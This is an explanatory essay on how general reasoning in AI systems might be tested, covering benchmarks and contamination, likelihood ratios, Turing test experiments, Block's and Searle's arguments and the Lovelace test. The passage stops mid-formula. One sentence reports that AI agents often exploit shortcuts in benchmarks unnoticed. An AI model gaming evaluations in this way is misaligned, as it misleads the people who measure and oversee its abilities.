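# Tests for recognising general reasoning in AI systems

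## What would a test of general reasoning have to show?

A test of general reasoning checks whether an AI system can work out what to do across many kinds of problem, including kinds it has not met before. The rival explanation for a good result is that the system is reproducing its training material, perhaps with small changes. People have proposed such tests since at least 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing suggested judging machines by their conversation. Later proposals include making coffee in a stranger's home and starting a successful business. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* traces the coffee test to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence* (McPherson, 2021) lists the business test among several others.

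### The systems and their tests

Most of the disputed systems are language models. A language model is a neural network, a program built from layers of simple connected units, that developers train to predict text. Training repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network predicts well. Nobody writes its rules by hand, which is one reason why, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, the inner workings of these models remain poorly understood. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems. Many recent models also write out their working, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer, which makes them markedly better at mathematics, coding and science.

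An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, such as searching the web or running code, instead of giving one reply. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition. OpenAI stresses independent completion of tasks, while Anthropic stresses the model's control over its own steps and tools. The model runs inside a harness, the software that feeds it a task, keeps its notes and passes on its actions, so a score measures the model and the harness together. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a paper from Google DeepMind, recommend testing the whole system because developers often do not disclose the parts and users never interact with the model alone. They concede that a model will then seem more intelligent when only its harness has improved.

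A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. GSM8K, for instance, is a set of grade-school word problems meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, and a model scores a point when its answer exactly matches the correct one. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the construct validity of 445 benchmarks. Of those that defined what they were measuring, nearly half used a contested definition, and only 53.4% of all the benchmarks came with any evidence of construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that most researchers nonetheless report scores as if they were the ability itself.

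### What people mean by AGI

Most arguments about general reasoning are framed as arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system with the breadth of human intellectual ability. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. It has no agreed definition, but most proposed definitions are based on breadth of ability, ability to learn, or economic output.

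Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, judge general intelligence by breadth. They define an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they score ten equally weighted abilities taken from a standard psychological model of human cognition. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Burnell and colleagues also list ten faculties, though a different ten. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) raises the worry that a collection of narrow abilities may not amount to general intelligence, and that nobody can say when such a list is complete.

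François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" in a passage quoted in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), meaning how readily a system gains skill at new tasks, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. On this view, a program that plays a hundred games after long training on each has shown very little intelligence. A weakness of the definition is that it is unclear what counts as learning. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* raises the question of whether picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt should qualify, and warns that broad enough training could produce a convincing imitation of learning.

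OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economic output, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition usefully refers to something people can observe, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) objects that it leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. *agi (disambiguation)*, a history of the term from jasmi.news, finds that definitions of AGI have shifted over the decades from the ability to handle any new task towards what is measurable and achievable.

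The same system can pass under one definition and fail under another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on learning efficiency or a full psychological profile, and it remained undecided under economic definitions for lack of evidence that the systems were replacing workers. A single author chose the definitions and did the scoring, so the particular verdicts deserve limited trust. But even if some of them are wrong, the definitions measure different quantities, so there is no reason to expect them to agree.

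General reasoning is narrower than AGI in the breadth sense. It is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues call on-the-spot reasoning, which is solving novel problems that habit and learned schemas cannot handle alone. This is one of the ten abilities in their definition of AGI. GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 for it and 0 out of 10 for storing new long-term memories, so a system could reason fairly generally and still be far from AGI on their definition. A system could also, conceivably, do a great deal of paid work without reasoning generally, if enough of the work were routine. Chollet's definition comes closest to general reasoning, since a system has to learn when it meets a new kind of problem.

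The psychologist Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". She argues that different problems need different abilities and that these can conflict, as in young children, who learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly. She may well be right that no single faculty underlies intelligence, but general reasoning does not require one. A system could reason generally by using different methods for different kinds of unfamiliar problem.

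### Necessary signs, sufficient signs and internal evidence

A necessary sign of general reasoning is a result that any system with the ability must produce, and a sufficient sign is one that only such a system could produce. People often confuse the two. Burnell and colleagues offer necessary signs of human-like generality. They list ten faculties and say that a system that lags behind people in any one of them "cannot match the generality of human intelligence". On their account, passing on a single faculty is not enough to show that a system has that generality.

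Sufficient signs are much harder to find. McPherson argues that general intelligence includes adapting to unforeseen circumstances, and that no single task announced in advance can show this, because someone can build a system for that task. The standard example is Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov but could do nothing else of note. McPherson expects other tasks that now seem to need general intelligence to be "downgraded" in the same way. Believers in AI progress call this moving the goalposts, and Hendrycks and colleagues complain that the criteria for AGI keep shifting. Downgrading a task can be reasonable, because a narrow program's success can show that the task doesn't need general intelligence. But if sceptics can downgrade any task after a system has done it, the claim that a system has general intelligence becomes untestable. The fair remedy is for sceptics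 to state beforehand what a narrow system could not do.

Necessary signs also have a practical problem, because systems can fail tests for irrelevant reasons. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks in their review required answers in a particular format that could itself cause a model to make mistakes. Failing for that reason is little evidence about a model's ability to reason.

All of these are behavioural tests, which judge a system only by what it says or does. Burnell and colleagues chose this approach to avoid favouring any design of machine, and people judge one another in much the same way. However, a system that recalls an answer gets the same mark as one that works it out, and Bean and colleagues note that for many abilities the route to the answer matters as much as the answer. Internal evidence, meaning evidence from the computations inside a system, could in principle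 distinguish the two. A chain of thought is text that the model produces, so it counts as behaviour even though it looks like internal evidence.

### Passing without the ability

The best-known way for a model to pass a test without the ability it is meant to measure is contamination, the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in the model's training data. This can happen without dishonesty, because developers gather text from the web, where many benchmarks are posted. According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), a scrape can pick up the benchmark's own files, blog posts and teaching materials that work through the problems, or practice sets that resemble them, and some developers add the questions on purpose to raise their leaderboard rankings. Deleting exact copies helps only partly, because paraphrases and translations keep the structure of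 a problem while changing its words.

*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) uses a still wider notion, which covers exact copies, items with the same meaning, and items from the same source as the test, such as the other half of a randomly split benchmark. The last category is debatable, since students who work through old exam papers do much the same and their results still count. Whether such practice spoils a test depends on the claim being tested. It doesn't undermine a claim that a model can do school mathematics, because practice is how anyone learns to do it. It does undermine a claim that the model can handle kinds of problem it has not met, because the kinds of problem in the test are no longer new to it.

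*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment on how much leaked test questions can raise a model's scores. The researchers trained one copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 15,000 clean examples, and another on 10,000 clean examples plus the full contents of six benchmarks, repeated three times. The average score on those benchmarks rose from 42.47% to 53.27%. The score on a 2025 competition mathematics exam rose from 21.67% to 40%, while the score on another competition set did not change. A copy trained on 1.2 million clean examples did better still, averaging 61.18%. A score of 53% alone would therefore not show whether a model had trained on leaked questions or had simply had more practice.

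Testers have no reliable way to detect whether a model has already seen the test questions, a problem known as contamination. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical work, cites an experiment in which commercial models correctly guessed the incorrect answer options that testers had hidden from multiple-choice questions, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions. It also cites a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable detection method. It concludes that many high scores may be free of contamination, but that testers can rarely rule it out. Burnell and colleagues, who work for a company that builds these models, also take the problem seriously and want private test questions that no model has seen.

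A test can mislead even when its questions are private. If a test of memory for historical events lets the system search the internet, it measures searching instead. According to Lassiter and Bent, agents often exploit shortcuts in benchmarks, and few evaluations catch them. The sampled questions can also be unintentionally easy. Bean and colleagues give the example of an exam taken without calculators, which uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so success on it does not predict success with larger numbers. When a field spends years trying to raise scores on one benchmark, the methods that survive are the ones that suit that benchmark, even if no questions leak.

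### How much a pass is worth

Since hardly any real test gives a strictly sufficient sign, the useful question is how far a pass should move someone's opinion. The tool for this is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the result is if the system reasons generally than if it does not:

$$\text{odds after a pass} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{reasons generally})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{does not})}$$

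Suppose a system has a 20% probability of being a general reasoner before the test, and that general reasoners pass 90% of the time and other systems 30% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3. Among 1,000 such systems, 180 of the 200 general reasoners would pass, as would 240 of the 800 others. General reasoners would account for 180 of the 420 passes, so a pass raises the probability from 20% to about 43%. A pass is therefore evidence of general reasoning, but a system that passes is still more likely than not to lack the ability.

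If contamination raises the others' pass rate to 80%, 640 of them now pass, while general reasoners do exactly as well as before. The ratio falls to 1.125, and a pass raises the probability only to about 22%, so the test is barely worth running. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) makes the same point about single questions: the more exposure a question has had, the less well it separates strong systems from weak ones. Easy questions leak most, so the remaining information tends to come from the hard ones.

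The same arithmetic applies to failure. In the clean version, general reasoners fail 10% of the time and other systems fail 70% of the time, so a failure lowers the probability that a system is a general reasoner from 20% to about 3%. In the limiting cases, passing is a strictly necessary sign of general reasoning if general reasoners never fail, and a strictly sufficient sign if other systems never pass.

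Passing two independent tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would give a combined ratio of 9 and raise the 20% probability to about 69%. But if both tests leaked into the training data through the same web scrape, the passes aren't independent, and the second adds very little.

The numbers in the example are invented, and the most important one, the pass rate of systems that do not reason generally, is very hard to measure. Measuring it directly would require capable systems already known to lack general reasoning, but the test is supposed to determine which systems lack it. A sceptic and a believer can accept the same score and formula and still disagree because they estimate that rate differently. The calculation also treats general reasoning as something a system either has or lacks, though it probably comes in degrees.

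Each kind of test below is a bet about what a system without general reasoning could not do.

| Kind of test | What it takes as the sign |
|---|---|
| Conversation | Talk or writing that people cannot tell from a person's |
| New ideas | A proof, design or discovery that nobody gave the system |
| Unfamiliar tasks | Quick learning of a game or puzzle the system has not met |
| Jobs and mental tests | Work or psychological test scores on a level with people's |
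| Own code | Writing and improving software, including the software behind AI systems |
| Own goals | Steady pursuit of an outcome that nobody assigned |
| Internal evidence | Computations inside the system that carry out steps of reasoning or represent a goal |

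## Can conversation or writing show that a machine reasons?

People proposed conversation as a test of machines long before computers existed. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), the philosopher René Descartes allowed that someone might build a machine that uttered words, or even cried out when touched. But he denied that any machine could vary its words to reply sensibly to whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can.

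Descartes described reason as a universal instrument that serves in every kind of situation, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of its parts for each action. A talking machine would need a separate arrangement for every remark that anyone might make to it, and he thought it practically impossible to fit enough of them into one machine. This is a good argument against clockwork, but it fails against a machine in which the same parts can produce many different replies, which nobody had seen in 1637. A sensible reply is still a good sign of reason, because answering a remark that nobody prepared for is close to what general reasoning means.

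### Turing's imitation game

Alan Turing's version, published in 1950, began as a party game for three people. Player A is a man and player B is a woman. Player C, the interrogator, sits in another room, knows them only as X and Y, and exchanges written messages with both. C has to work out which is which, while A tries to mislead C and B tries to help. Turing then asked whether C would be wrong as often if a machine took A's part. He proposed this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. Most modern experimenters use a simpler game in which a machine and a person both claim to be human. The machine passes if interrogators do no better than the 50% they would get by guessing.

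The five-minute figure comes from a forecast in the same paper. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about $10^9$ binary digits (125 megabytes) would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not the pass mark, but people have confused the two. In 2014, a chatbot named Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced 33% of its judges that it was human, and the organisers announced that it had passed. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) traces that announcement to the forecast and suggests that the boy's age may have made the judges more tolerant of his limited conversation.

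Turing expected interrogators to set problems, and his examples include a request for a sonnet, a chess position, and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The imaginary player takes thirty seconds over the sum and gets it wrong by 100. To pass for a person, a machine has to hide how good it is at arithmetic, so from the beginning the game rewarded seeming human as well as being intelligent.

The request for a sonnet alludes to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet out of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and that the same goes for other people. As a more practical test, he proposed questioning the author about the sonnet. In his example, an examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's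 day" in the first line, and the author answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, and the author objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing likened this to a viva voce, an oral examination that shows whether someone understands a thing or has "learnt it parrot fashion" (quoted in Rapaport, 2026, *Has AI Succeeded?*).

This doesn't show whether the author felt anything, but it is a very good check on reasoning, because answers to questions the examiner invents on the spot are much harder to copy than a finished sonnet. (The Lovelace test, which concerns original work, covers whether producing the sonnet could itself be a sign of reasoning.) Turing's example would be a poor choice today. Language models' training data contain a great deal of commentary on Shakespeare, so the examiner would need a new poem.

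### The modern results

Most early experiments with language models were two-party tests, in which a judge talked to one partner and decided whether it was human. *Who are you?* describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats and spotted a bot only 60% of the time. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) found that judges took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of five-minute conversations, but took real humans for human in 67%. With only one partner, a judge has to compare the machine with an imagined person, and can err by calling nearly everyone human.

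Jones and Bergen therefore switched to a three-party test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Their *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026) gives the full design. They recruited 126 undergraduates from the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, an online platform for finding research participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator used a split screen to message a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then judged which was human. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

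The AI systems were three language models and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows hand-written rules. The models received a basic prompt with instructions to convince the interrogator in a Turing test that they were human, along with recent news and facts about the study. In other games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B received a persona prompt, which added instructions to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators chose the AI system over the real person as the human.

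| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 did significantly better than the people it competed against, in both groups. Its well-known 73% is cited in a 2026 piece in *Nature* as support for the claim that machines already have human-level intelligence. The same model's 36% without the persona is at least as informative. Instructions to use slang doubled its success rate, but they are very unlikely to have doubled its ability to reason. GPT-4o, which can write programs and solve mathematical problems, did no better than ELIZA. Failing this test is therefore very weak evidence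 that a system cannot reason.

Passing is better evidence, because ELIZA never came close to 50%. Jones and Bergen argue that a model can fail for superficial reasons but cannot succeed through superficial tricks alone, since it has to seem more human than half of the real people. Passing is good evidence that a model seems human but much weaker evidence that it reasons, because interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They mostly explained their verdicts by citing writing style and the flow of the conversation, and some of the most accurate verdicts judged a witness human because the witness didn't know something. Bergen concluded in an interview with PsyPost that the test is "increasingly" a measure of humanlikeness, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*.

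Turing's forecast is also a low bar. Interrogators facing GPT-4.5 without its persona were right 64% of the time, so the model met the forecast but fell short of the usual pass mark. Against ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, they were right 77% of the time, only seven points above Turing's figure.

### Longer games and better judges

Five minutes is a short time for an interrogator to hold two conversations. Jones and Bergen ran a second experiment in which 205 people from Prolific played 396 games of exactly fifteen minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators chose GPT-5 over the real person in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. LLaMa had scored 65% in five-minute games with Prolific participants, but a drop of that size could easily be chance. Even with ten more minutes, people could not reliably identify the two language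 models.

Temtsin and colleagues think that any time limit departs from Turing's instructions. They ran 37 games without one at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, and only one participant misidentified the language model, GPT-4-Turbo. They conclude that claims that a machine has passed the test are premature. That seems too strong, because their result may reflect the model as much as the lack of a time limit. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and GPT-4o, which is also older than those two, did badly even in five-minute games. Separating the two effects would require untimed games with a newer model and a good persona.

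Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, came closer to this in Finland. They expected a model to struggle in Finnish, which has much less training text than English and differs a good deal between its formal and everyday forms. In May 2026, 36 participants each questioned another participant and ChatGPT 5.2 in games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. Their final verdicts were right 17 times and wrong 16 times, with 3 undecided.

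The Finnish experiment is also relevant to the persona problem. Bergen told PsyPost that the models can appear human but are perhaps less able to work out what appearing human would take, and working out what to do is the ability in question. In the American experiments, the researchers worked this out for the model. Segersven and Henttonen instead gave ChatGPT the same description of the game that the human players received and asked it to write its own instructions, adding only a rule that its answers should be about as long as the human's. The model still passed, so it is harder to attribute its success to a clever prompt-writer.

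The result has limits. Although the games were long, judges asked only about five questions each. "Passed" means that the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from guessing, but with only 36 games, the data are also compatible with judges being right nearly two times in three. When judges relied on linguistic cues, such as colloquial Finnish, they were wrong more often than right, whereas questions about the known weaknesses of language models tended to help.

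There is less evidence about expert judges. Jones and Bergen leave specialists in AI and psychology to future work, though they found that people who knew more about language models were no better at spotting them. Segersven and Henttonen describe the closest thing to an expert panel, an earlier test among rock climbers. The model gave the right facts and slang but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Speech is also harder to fake. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of spoken dialogue, human judges classified about 73% of conversations correctly, while nine AI models acting as judges averaged 45%.

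### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass any test of this kind without thinking. Its programmers would write down every sensible conversation of up to an hour. Each time the judge typed something, the machine would find a stored conversation that began with everything said so far and print the next line. Block thought that such a machine would have the intelligence of a toaster. If he is right, intelligence cannot consist in passing a test of conversation.

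Nobody could build Block's machine, and the reason is worth calculating. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible conversations that are 1,000 tokens long is

$$50{,}000^{1{,}000} = 10^{1{,}000 \times \log_{10} 50{,}000} \approx 10^{4{,}699}$$

The observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms. The table would be too large to build even if it left out the gibberish, which makes up nearly all of these conversations, and stored only one reply to each thing that the judge might say. If the judge writes 500 of the tokens and has just two sensible choices for each, the table must cover $2^{500}$ cases, or about $10^{150}$.

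The computer scientist Stuart Shieber used this fact in 2007 to defend the test. A lookup table is logically possible, but it would not fit in any machine of feasible size, so such a machine must be doing something else if it passes. Shieber compared the test to an interactive proof, in which a questioner who cannot check a claim directly sends unpredictable challenges, and each correct answer makes it less likely that the other side is bluffing.

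This reply succeeds against the table itself. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers (about $4 \times 10^{11}$), which is too few to store an answer for every remark, so it must compute its replies to new remarks. Descartes argued that no machine could converse because none could hold enough prepared replies. Some machines now do converse, so his premise implies that they have something better than a stock of prepared replies.

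Shieber's argument rules out a lookup table because of its size, but a program that isn't a table need not reason generally. It could combine flexible templates, partly memorised passages and patterns typical of small talk, all of which are compact enough to escape the argument. How much these methods can achieve depends on how predictable the judge is. In the five-minute games, a typical interrogator sent about four messages to each witness. If each message had ten tokens, with two real choices for each token, there would be $2^{40}$ cases, about a trillion, which a large computer could store. With ten choices for each token there would be $10^{40}$ cases, which no computer could store. Real small talk is probably nearer to the second figure, so I would not expect a table to pass even here. But many of those cases could share a reply, and a shallow program has its best chance with a judge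 who asks what everyone asks. An hour of chat about the weekend may therefore be weaker evidence of general reasoning than one unusual logic problem.

Block's argument also still holds as a point about definitions. If a lookup table could pass the test in principle, whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its answers, which a transcript does not show.

### Searle's Chinese room

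The philosopher John Searle raised a different objection in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in questions in Chinese. The man matches the shapes of the characters, follows the rules, and passes back answers so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker. He still understands no Chinese. Since he does everything a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

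The best-known answer is that the man is only one part of the system, and the whole system, including the rules and his notes, understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head, and would still not understand Chinese. Defenders of this answer respond that he would then contain a second system that understands Chinese even though he does not. Another answer is that the symbols would gain meaning if the room controlled a robot with cameras and limbs. Searle thought that the cameras would only send in more symbols. A third answer supposes that the rules reproduce the firing of each neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, in which case it is hard to see what the room lacks. Searle responded that a simulated brain need not have a mind, just as a simulated rainstorm does not make anyone wet.

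Philosophers still disagree about Searle's Chinese room argument, but most of the disagreement concerns understanding, not reasoning. Suppose that someone keeps passing new kinds of logic puzzle into the room, and that the man inside produces correct solutions by following the rules. Then the room can work out what to do across many kinds of problem, whether or not anything in it understands Chinese. Someone could accept Searle's argument entirely and still think that the room is capable of general reasoning.

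### Does language bring everything else with it?

The Swedish poet Esaias Tegnér wrote that what is dimly said is dimly thought. *AI and its consequences for the written word* observes that people who admire chatbots tend to reverse this and conclude that what is clearly said must be clearly thought. The inference isn't valid, though its conclusion may be true.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, makes a much bolder claim, that mastering language makes every other task possible. The case for this is stronger than it first sounds, because people can describe almost any task in words and have written down countless examples of themselves doing such tasks. To continue a page of accounts correctly, a system has to add. To supply the last line of a proof, it needs some mathematics, and to continue an argument between two friends, it needs some idea of what each of them wants. A system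 that could continue any text perfectly would have to be able to do nearly everything that people do in writing.

No actual system continues text perfectly, however. A model could predict most of the words on a page of accounts and still get the total wrong. Some skills are also poorly recorded in writing, which may be why the model in the climbing test wrote so little about fear. And when a language model does well at mathematics today, it is partly because of further training on solving problems.

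The standard objection is that people can lose language and still reason. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues reported on three people with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. They could no longer use grammar to tell who did what to whom in a sentence, but they could still do subtractions in which the order of the numbers mattered. So in adult humans, at least some reasoning does not depend on working language.

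I think this objection is weaker than it looks. It shows that reasoning can survive without language, whereas Agüera y Arcas claims that a machine with full command of language would be able to reason. Refuting him would require a fluent speaker who cannot reason. Varley's patients do make such a speaker more plausible, since if the brain handles grammar and arithmetic separately, a machine might acquire one without the other. But a machine that learns everything from text may not separate them as the brain does. The direct way to test whether command of language brings the ability to do every other task is to set the machine those tasks. Andrew Ng's variant of the Turing test partly does this by giving the machine work to do.

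### Being taken for intelligent

Rapaport argues that whether people take a machine to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence really is. He connects this with another of Turing's forecasts, that by the end of the twentieth century the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Rapaport thinks the use of words has changed, but educated opinion has not yet caught up.

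He distinguishes credulous judges, who have a friendly conversation, notice nothing odd and treat the machine as intelligent, from incredulous judges, who are experts probing for weaknesses. Most people are credulous judges without knowing it, for instance when they accept the AI-written summary above their Google results as they would an answer from a knowledgeable person.

Rapaport is surely right about the social consequences. A fraudster's chatbot only needs to be believed, and people will trust or confide in a machine because of what they think it is. But a credulous public's belief is weak evidence of reasoning, because people would believe the same of any sufficiently fluent system. His incredulous judge is more useful, but possibly unfair. He says this judge implicitly compares the machine with an ideally intelligent human who has most of the features that experts associate with intelligence,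 and plenty of real people would fail that comparison. His better suggestion is to ask whether any system has consistently passed many such tests with many judges, rather than asking about "the" Turing test.

### Distinguishability between any two agents

If the trouble with human judges is that they ask about the weekend, one solution is to replace them. Mitropolsky (2026), in *What is Intelligence?*, proposes a version of the test for any two agents, A and B. B acts as the judge. It talks either to another copy of itself or to A pretending to be B, with equal odds, and then guesses which. A passes if B does hardly better than chance:

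$$A \ge_\epsilon B \quad \text{if} \quad P(B \text{ guesses correctly}) \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small allowance. If A can pass as B but B cannot pass as A, Mitropolsky counts A as more intelligent. He reasons that A can then do everything B can do, as far as B can tell. Turing's test is the special case in which B is human. Mitropolsky also expects the test to resist contamination, because it has no fixed questions to leak and models that have read about it should become better judges as well as better imitators.

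Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, tried this on nine language models in 2,160 games. The scores ranked the models in roughly the same order as ordinary leaderboards do, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 at the top and the small model Ministral 8B at the bottom. In the human-judged test, by contrast, GPT-4o and ELIZA came out level. The questions probably explain much of the difference. About 63% of the conversations the researchers analysed included a question about mathematics, science, coding or facts, or a request for an explanation, whereas human interrogators used logic or mathematics in only 3% of theirs. Good judges also did better with more turns. In a small run, Claude caught Gemini's imitation 40% of the time after one turn and 90% of the time with three or more.

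Still, passing as another model depends partly on knowing its habits. Most conversations included questions about style or identity, and an agent that has never encountered B may fail to imitate it however clever it is. Mitropolsky and colleagues give the extreme case of an agent whose copies all share a password. Letting the imitator question a copy of B beforehand solves that problem, but it sometimes made the models' imitations worse, perhaps because they exaggerated what they had just seen.

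The ordering is not entirely consistent either. If A can pass as B, and B can pass as C, then A should be able to pass as C, but with no allowance for error this held in just under 60% of cases. A relation that fails so often is hard to interpret as "more intelligent than". Another difficulty is that a model can do well as an imitator and poorly as a judge. GPT-5.4 was the best imitator of the nine, fooling its judges 91% of the time, but as a judge it was right only 55% of the time.

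Even a perfectly consistent ordering would only rank the models relative to one another. All nine could be reproducing their training material with varying skill, and the scores would not show where on the scale reasoning begins. Adding humans to the pool would give the scale a fixed point, but the models would then have to pass as human again, which includes imitating slang and arithmetic mistakes.

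## Can producing ideas it was never given show that a system reasons?

A system that converses well may still be repeating what it has read. Several tests try to rule this out by looking for an idea that neither the system's makers nor its training data could have supplied. They go back to 1843, when the mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She said it could not originate anything and could only do what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied in 1950 that machines often took him by surprise. But surprise is a poor measure of originality, because programmers' own mistakes can surprise them too.

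### The Lovelace test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, turned Lovelace's remark into a test. They thought that the Turing test encouraged programmers to build tricksters, systems whose makers know perfectly well that there is no mind behind the words. Their own test therefore depends on what the makers know. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, gives the conditions. An artificial agent A, designed by H, passes if and only if:

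- A produces an output o;
- A produced o by a process that it can repeat, not through a fluke hardware error;
- H, or someone with H's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how A produced o.

The second condition excludes lucky accidents. In an example quoted in *The Lovelace Test Responds*, a robot in a car factory attaches a spare tyre to the bumper by mistake, and some designers see the result as the start of a new kind of car. Nobody would credit the robot with the invention. If a software bug caused the mistake, the robot could repeat it, but its programmers could trace the bug, so the robot would fail the third condition.

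The third condition, that the designers cannot explain how the system produced its output, was demanding in 2001 because they could usually trace what a hand-written program had done. Neural networks make it far too easy to meet. The developers of a language model cannot explain in detail why it put eggs before milk in a shopping list. Since the model can write such lists again and no hardware has failed, it passes the Lovelace test by writing one.

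Riedl makes the opposite complaint, that nothing can pass. Given enough time, anyone with the resources to build A could also explain o and, if A is a learning system, work out what data it must have learned from. The two complaints assume different standards of explanation. Developers can always say that a network learned from certain text and that its output follows from the resulting connection strengths, so the test is impossible to pass if that counts as an explanation. If they must instead explain step by step why the network chose one plot twist over another, the test is trivial to pass, because they can almost never do so. The verdict also depends on what researchers know at the time. The same story from the same network could pass today and fail in ten years because researchers had learned to trace the network's computations.

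Bringsjord anticipated the point about opaque networks in an interview with Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), where he said that people often understand the task well even when they cannot follow the machine. He discussed AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and played one move that defied all convention. Bringsjord considers Go intrinsically easy because a simple algorithm could play it perfectly given enough time, so he doesn't count even a baffling move as origination. Nobody has an algorithm for writing like the novelist Flannery O'Connor, so a novel "of the right sort" would impress him if he could first check that nobody had stored any of it in the machine.

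This is an improvement, but the evidence for reasoning then comes almost entirely from the choice of task, when it was supposed to come from the designers' ignorance. The test is also less useful now that programs that write fiction are common. Whether their novels are of the right sort is largely a matter of taste. Checking for stored passages would mean searching all of a model's training data, and would still miss borrowed plots.

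The interviewer, Robert Marks, suggested that AlphaGo would be creative if it could play draughts without further programming. Bringsjord replied that this would be mere problem-solving. He said a machine would show a kind of creativity one step higher if it took something people had built for one purpose and did something completely different with it, but that even this would fall short of true origination. For general reasoning, though, these lower-ranked examples are better evidence than the novel, because they involve working out what to do with an unfamiliar problem.

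### Riedl's revision

Riedl's own version does not depend on what the designers know. A human evaluator chooses a type of artefact, such as a story or a painting, and sets constraints in ordinary language. A referee with expertise in that type of artefact vetoes any combination that an average person could not realistically meet. The system passes if the evaluator agrees that the result belongs to the chosen type and meets every constraint. The result need not be beautiful or better than an unskilled person could make. Riedl's example is a love story in which aliens kidnap the boy and the girl has to save the world with a talking cat.

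To compare systems, each evaluator starts with one constraint and adds another each time the system succeeds. If there are $|H|$ evaluators, and the system first fails evaluator $i$ on the test with $n_i$ constraints, its score is

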